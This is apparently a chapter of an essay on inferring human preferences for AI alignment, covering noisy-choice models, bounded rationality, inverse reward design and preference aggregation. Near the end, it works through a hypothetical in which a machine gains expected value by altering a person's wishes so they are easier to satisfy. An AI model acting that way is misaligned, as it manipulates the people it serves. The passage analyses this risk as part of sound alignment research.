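So far the robot has had to learn what one person wants. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) considers N people and machines that have to agree about M objectives. They agree if, with high probability, any two of their estimates of each objective's expected value differ by at most ε. Unlike the players in an assistance game, they may start with different priors.

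Nayebi proves that in some cases, any method for N participants to reach agreement on M objectives requires them to exchange at least on the order of M × N<sup>2</sup> × log(1/ε) bits, even if they all have unlimited computing power. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of participants quadruples it. This is manageable for a short list of objectives but prohibitive if people have a separate objective for each of an enormous number of situations.

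Participants with limited computing power may need far longer to agree. In Nayebi's model, they can only score individual situations and draw samples from one another's beliefs. The time the method may need grows exponentially with the number of possible situations, and each step takes longer when it involves asking people instead of machines. In one example, two participants share a prior and need only rough agreement on a single objective, yet the upper bound on the number of operations has about 19 trillion digits. This bound applies to one method, which also has to make the participants look almost like perfect reasoners, so it does not show that agreement must take that long.

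Nayebi's lower bound on sampling is better evidence of a real obstacle. For one family of methods, two participants whose priors differ by a small amount ν may need at least on the order of 1/ν samples before they exchange their first message. That number can be extremely large if they disagree only about a very rare situation. The robot that missed a 1% chance of disaster had a mild version of this problem.

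*Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. It argues that no such system can simultaneously represent diverse values closely, stay robust to attacks and changed conditions, and need only a manageable amount of data and computing power.

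Nayebi recommends agreeing on a small set of objectives and concentrating tests on the most dangerous situations, because uniform coverage is infeasible. The lower bounds support this advice, but they describe worst cases with specially constructed priors. Many real problems have structure that an assistant can use. The assistant in the building game could help even though there were 10<sup>400</sup> possible houses, because houses have regular shapes and the reward counts each block separately.

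## Inferring what people want when people are limited too

Someone who loses a game of chess has made a mistake that led to a forced loss. Russell points out that a machine that watched the game and assumed the players were perfectly rational might conclude that the loser wanted to lose. Any machine that serves human preferences has a version of this problem, because it must learn those preferences largely from what people do, and people have limited time, memory and attention. In an assistance game, the designer therefore has to supply a model of how people with given preferences behave. If the model is wrong, the machine will misread what people want.

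### Treating mistakes as noise

The most common model assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If Q(a) is the value of option a to a person, she chooses it with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(βQ(a))

The number β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always choosing the best. Suppose tea is worth 2 to her and coffee is worth 1. If β is 1, she chooses tea with probability e<sup>2</sup> / (e<sup>2</sup> + e) = 0.73. If β is 3, the probability is 0.95.

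With this model, a machine can infer that someone wants to win even if she occasionally blunders. Suppose a chess player chooses between a sound move and a losing one on each turn. If she wants to win, the sound move is worth 1 and the losing move 0, and if she wants to lose, the values are reversed. With β = 2, she makes the losing move 12% of the time if she wants to win and 88% of the time if she wants to lose. A single blunder is evidence that she wants to lose, but each sound move is equally strong evidence that she wants to win. After thirty sound moves and one blunder, the machine can be almost certain that she wants to win.

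Repeated mistakes are harder to explain as random error. Suppose the player looks three moves ahead, and capturing a certain pawn loses the game on the fourth. She will probably fall for this trap whenever she meets it. If she does so in ten games, the model treats each capture as a separate accident, although all ten have the same cause. It therefore multiplies the odds that she wants to lose by e<sup>20</sup>, or about 485 million.

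Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, identify the flaw in the noisy-choice model: the probability of an action depends on its true value, but not on how hard that value is to work out. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) makes a similar point. It proves how accurately a machine can recover the preferences of someone who fits the model, but such a person would need perfect estimates of the value of every action.

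Developers use the same model when they train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers. An even split between two answers could mean that they are equally good, or that one has a serious flaw that few people notice. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that this ambiguity can reverse a ranking. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C. People prefer A to B and A to C 60% of the time each, but the difference between B and C is easy to see, so they prefer B to C 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if each pair gets 100 votes, B gets 128 votes in total and A gets 120, so the standard model ranks B first.

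Xing looked for this kind of inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models' answers. The votes covered 32 models, and no single set of scores could explain them (p = 0.008), though the misfit was small. Uneven attention could have caused this, and so could differences in taste among the many voters.

Response times can help distinguish a close call from a difference that is hard to see. In one experiment, 25 people compared the angles of bars. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. The time taken on a single choice revealed a little about the size of the gap, while the choice itself revealed almost nothing. Xing cautions that the experiment tested perception, not preference.

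### Why behaviour alone is not enough

More data of the same kind cannot solve the general problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function, which represents what she wants, and a planner, which turns what she wants into behaviour. The machine sees only the behaviour and has to infer both. The chess player's moves fit at least four combinations:

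| What she wants | How she chooses her moves |
|---|---|
| To win | Picks the move that looks best for her aim, three moves ahead |
| To lose | Picks the move that looks worst for her aim, three moves ahead |
| To make exactly the moves she makes | Does what she wants |
| Nothing | Makes these moves whatever she wants |

All four predict the same move in every position, so watching more games cannot distinguish them. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every reward function fits any behaviour when paired with a suitable planner. Their proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward, like the one in the last row. This holds even when the machine already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observations would not remove the ambiguity.

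When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and the programs for the last two rows contain hardly anything more. The program for the second row is the program for the first with the reward and the planner both reversed. Preferring the simplest description therefore does not distinguish a person's wishes from their exact opposite. Counting the program's running time as well does not help.

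They also argue that the true explanation is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify every human bias in detail. For example, in one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, but even if it is wrong, simplicity still cannot distinguish between the first two rows.

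Yet people infer one another's wishes all the time, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and think machines should use them too.

One way to justify an assumption about planning is to study people whose goals are known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work that assumes professional tennis players want to win and infers from their serves what they believe about their chances. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites a study that estimated drivers' skill by assuming they did not want to hit obstacles. A machine could then apply what it learned about planning to cases where the goal is unknown, provided people plan the same way in those cases.

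Evidence about how someone reached a decision can also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win. If she based the decision on the cards, she probably expects to win and wants the money. If she based it on his confident manner, she probably expects to lose and wants to please him. Her call fits either goal, but a machine could tell which she had from a record of her reasoning, as long as it understood what each step meant.

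### The person as a bounded-optimal program

Bounded optimality can supply the missing assumption about planning. Russell and Subramanian started from an objective and asked which program best serves it on given hardware. To learn what someone wants, a machine can reverse the question. It takes the person's behaviour as the program l and her brain as the architecture M, and looks for an objective U that makes l the best program M can run:

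V<sub>U</sub>(l, M, **E**) ≥ V<sub>U</sub>(l′, M, **E**) for every program l′ that M can run

In the chess example, capturing the pawn looks like the better choice to a player who wants to win and can look only three moves ahead. If it looks better by 1 and β is again 2, she captures it 88% of the time, while a player who wants to lose captures it 12% of the time. A machine that knows how far she can look ahead should therefore count all ten captures as evidence that she wants to win rather than lose.

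The assumption also rules out the second row of the table, because a program that always picks the worst move for its own aim is not the best program for that aim. It does not rule out the last two rows, because her program is optimal if U rewards exactly the moves she makes, and all programs tie for best if U gives every history the same score. To rule those out, the machine needs a further assumption, for example that people care about outcomes like winning rather than about each separate move.

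The psychologist Tom Griffiths supports this approach in *Humans* (2019), where he imagines a superintelligent machine trying to work out what people want. The machine should not conclude that people don't want a cure for cancer just because they haven't found one. He argues that it needs a general theory of how agents with limited resources should act. His own version, resource rationality, subtracts the cost of computation from expected utility, and he cites bounded optimality as a close relative.

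Such a theory can explain some behavior that seems irrational, like an exaggerated fear of sharks. Someone deciding whether to swim can imagine only a few outcomes. If she imagined each as often as it happens, she would almost never think of a shark attack. Griffiths says that estimates from a small sample are most reliable when people imagine outcomes in proportion to their probability times the size of their utility. Suppose an attack has a probability of one in a million and is a million times as bad as an ordinary swim is good. She should then think of an attack half the time. This makes her overestimate the danger, but it keeps her from ignoring it. A machine that accounted for this would not assume that she stays ashore because she dislikes swimming.

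The political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that people eat too much sugar and fat even after learning that it harms them, which is not a failure of calculation. Griffiths agreed that limited resources do not explain all suboptimal behaviour. A taste for sugar could be explained as part of a program that was good when food was scarce. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that such explanations assume that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. A machine that made this assumption could give someone more sugar when she wants help eating less.

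### Goals inferred from limited plans

Experiments have tested whether modelling people's limits helps a machine infer their goals. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models a person who searches for a plan up to some limit, carries out the part she has found and then plans again. In one of the paper's mazes, a player wants one of three gems behind locked doors. She uses her only key to get closer to the blue gem, without realizing she needed to collect two more keys first. She can no longer reach it, but the method still infers that she wanted it.

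Eight people judged the players' goals in ten such mazes, including six with inefficient or failed plans. The method's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for a version of the noisy-choice model. Five people also produced behaviour themselves for the method to interpret. Three quarters of the way through each attempt, it identified the right goal 79% of the time in the gem mazes, which had three possible goals, and 73% of the time in a word-building task, which had five.

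The human samples were small, and agreement with human judges does not prove that an inference is correct. Griffiths says, for example, that people tend to expect others to be more rational than they are. The accuracy figures are better evidence, but the method only had to choose from a short list of final goals. Russell notes that limited minds also work through layers of subgoals. Someone writing an essay decides to write the introduction rather than choosing among all possible sequences of words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such layers for later work.

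Jacob and colleagues infer both what a person wants and her computing budget, such as how many moves ahead she searches. They first tested their method on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. It predicted 44% of the agents' next moves, compared with 20% for the noisy-choice model. It recovered the search limits almost perfectly, and the researchers suggest that the remaining errors came from misjudging how much the agents valued each exit. Even in a test where the agents behaved exactly as the method assumed, their wishes were harder to recover than their limits.

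The advantage was much smaller with human chess players. The method predicted 44.17% of their moves, compared with 43.77% for a rival that adjusted how much players relied on search instead of how long they searched. It sensibly inferred longer searches for stronger players and slower games. But it assumed that everyone wanted to win, so the experiment did not test whether a machine can distinguish a poor player from one who wants to lose.

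### Proposals that people can evaluate

People's limits also affect how they respond to help. A programmer may reject a large rewrite because checking it would take too long, and accept a small fix that improves the code less. An assistant that treats every rejection as dislike will wrongly conclude that she thought the rewrite was bad.

Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, model the probability that someone accepts a proposal as

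P(accept) = σ(κ[gain − ρ × g(d)])

Here σ turns any number into a probability, d is the proposal's distance from the present state, and g converts that distance into the difficulty of checking the proposal. The assistant must learn ρ, which measures how much this difficulty deters the person; κ, which measures how decisively she responds; and what she wants, which determines the gain.

In one of their examples, the gain equals the distance, g(d) is d<sup>2</sup>, κ is 1 and ρ is 0.5. The person accepts a proposal at distance 1 with probability 0.62, at distance 2 with probability 0.50 and at distance 3 with probability 0.18, although the last one is the best for her. By the formula for the information in one response, her response to the proposal at distance 3 gives about three times as much information about ρ as her response to the one at distance 2. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under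 fairly general conditions, the person will probably reject the proposal that reveals the most about ρ.

They then simulated users who wanted to reach the end of one of four branches in a network within five proposals. Their assistant looked two proposals ahead and considered what each response would teach it. When proposals were hard to check, it succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs, compared with 21.5% for an assistant that learned about the same user but planned only one proposal ahead. When proposals were easy to check, the assistant that looked two proposals ahead had no advantage.

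A second task allowed only two proposals. The new assistant always began with a less valuable proposal that would reveal the user's goal, and it succeeded 81.5% of the time. An assistant that looked equally far ahead but ignored what it would learn from the first response succeeded 55.5% of the time. This is good evidence that an assistant benefits from taking into account what it will learn when it plans. But the simulated users followed the same formula that the assistant used to interpret them, so the experiments do not show how well the formula describes real people.

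### The designer as a limited agent

A designer who writes down an objective is also a person with limited foresight. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore treat the stated objective as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose objectives that produce good behaviour in the situations they have in mind:

P(U<sub>s</sub> | U<sub>i</sub>) ∝ exp(β × V<sub>i</sub>(l<sub>s</sub>))

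This is the noisy-choice model again, with objectives as the options. U<sub>s</sub> is the stated objective, U<sub>i</sub> is a possible intended one, and V<sub>i</sub>(l<sub>s</sub>) is the score, under U<sub>i</sub>, of the behaviour that U<sub>s</sub> produces in the training environment. To infer the intended objective, the robot takes the probability that a designer who intended U<sub>i</sub> would state U<sub>s</sub> and multiplies it by the prior probability of U<sub>i</sub>. The first probability is scaled so that the probabilities of all the objectives the designer could have stated add up to one.

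The engineer Alice, for instance, trained her robot where there was no lava, so her stated objective is no evidence of how much she minds lava. Similarly, if a mail sorter's designer tested it only on postcodes that every network could read, the score of 0 for a wrong bin doesn't show how bad a wrong bin is.

The robot may still enter the lava even if it knows that it is uncertain about the lava's value. Suppose it considers lava equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and crossing saves 2 points of travel. Crossing is then worth 2 on average, so a robot that maximizes the average will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot plan for the worst plausible objective, under which crossing is worth −8, so it goes around.

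They tested this in a simulated grid. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. A robot that took the stated objective literally often crossed the lava, while one that used their method reliably avoided it in the simple versions. The second robot also did well with only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. Both robots did worse when the objective depended on a classifier that had never seen lava and could mistake it for the target.

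A robot that plans for the worst will also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key to solving this. The tests involved no human designers, and the formula assumes that designers choose objectives that work fairly well in the training environment. The practitioners who set Lunar Lander weights from total rewards alone mostly did badly. For designers like these, β should be low, and the robot would learn little from their stated objectives.

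Later work has extended the method. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate objective for each training environment and combines them into one estimate, so she doesn't have to find a single objective that works in all of them. It assumes that her errors in different environments are independent, so if she forgets the same thing every time, more objectives will not reveal it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the assumption that the designer chooses an approximately good objective for the training environment. Marklund and colleagues also treat the stated objective as an imperfect approximation of an unknown true one, but the agent in their model optimizes the stated objective literally, which leads to catastrophe.

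### People who disagree and people who change

Even an accurate model of each person does not settle what a machine should do when people want different things. In a passage of *Human Compatible* that Gardels quotes in *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell proposes that machines learn a separate model of each person's preferences. He denies that he wants to install one set of values in every machine. In a reply to Gardels, he says that a machine that maximized the sum of everyone's utilities would respect different values wherever an action affected only the people who held them. Where preferences conflict, he says, any decision-maker has to make trade-offs.

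Adding people's utilities requires a common scale, which their behaviour does not provide. Suppose Ann chooses her favourite of two policies 95% of the time and Bob chooses the other 73% of the time. If the machine uses the same β for both, it will infer that Ann cares about three times as much. But Bob may care just as much and pay less attention. In the noisy-choice model, multiplying a person's utilities by three and dividing their β by three leaves every choice probability the same, so the machine could change whose preference prevails in the total while fitting the evidence equally well. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise warns that a reward learned from many people's feedback depends on how their answers are combined.

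Some preferences are about other people. If two neighbours each want the bigger house, a machine cannot satisfy both by building more. Russell lists such preferences among the open problems.

People's preferences also change. Babies do not have the preferences of adults, and Russell suggests that people acquire many of theirs by absorbing whatever would explain the behaviour of those around them. A machine has to decide whether to serve the preferences a person has today, those she will have in ten years, or some average of the two. It might also change her preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as Russell says culture and propaganda have long done for people in power.

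Armstrong and Mindermann show how uncertainty about preferences can encourage a machine to change what people want. Suppose a machine can give someone 10 points by serving her present wishes. It could instead alter her so that she wants something easy to provide. That would be worth 9.9 points by her present wishes, or 100 if the new wish counted as genuine. If the machine thinks there is a 1% chance that it would count, altering her is worth 0.99 × 9.9 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.8 points, which is more than the 10 from serving her present wishes. A designer can prevent this by giving such wishes no weight, but then the machine may also ignore changes that people welcome, such as those from education.

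### Are preferences the right target?

Some critics think that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim even if a machine can infer them. The computer scientist W. Daniel Hillis, responding to Griffiths, said that he is bad at predicting what will make him happy, so he adopts goals as stand-ins. If he is typical, people's goals are imperfect measures of what will make them happy. A powerful machine that completely fulfilled those goals could then do harm in the same way as one that maximizes an incomplete objective.

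Gardels argues that people's ideas of a good life differ too much to measure on one scale. Russell's sum of utilities assumes that such a scale exists. Preferences formed under pressure are another problem. If propaganda has taught people to accept their place, a machine that gives them what they want will help keep them there.

Russell defends preferences by defining them broadly enough to cover everything from pizza to the survival of humanity. They rank complete futures, not just the next purchase. If Hillis cares about happiness more than his goals, then he prefers happiness. Russell adds that machines do not have to resolve every moral dilemma to avoid catastrophe, since the survival of humanity is not a dilemma.

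This answers Hillis in principle, but it makes preferences much harder to identify. Nobody has compared complete futures, so the machine must estimate what a person would prefer if she could compare them. Xing calls a similar target the deliberative reward, meaning the judgement someone would reach after taking in all the relevant information. That judgement may depend on the order in which she learns things and on who explains them. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of survey questions can change how people describe their own values. The designer has to decide which conditions are good for forming a judgement, and cannot determine this from the person's present behaviour.
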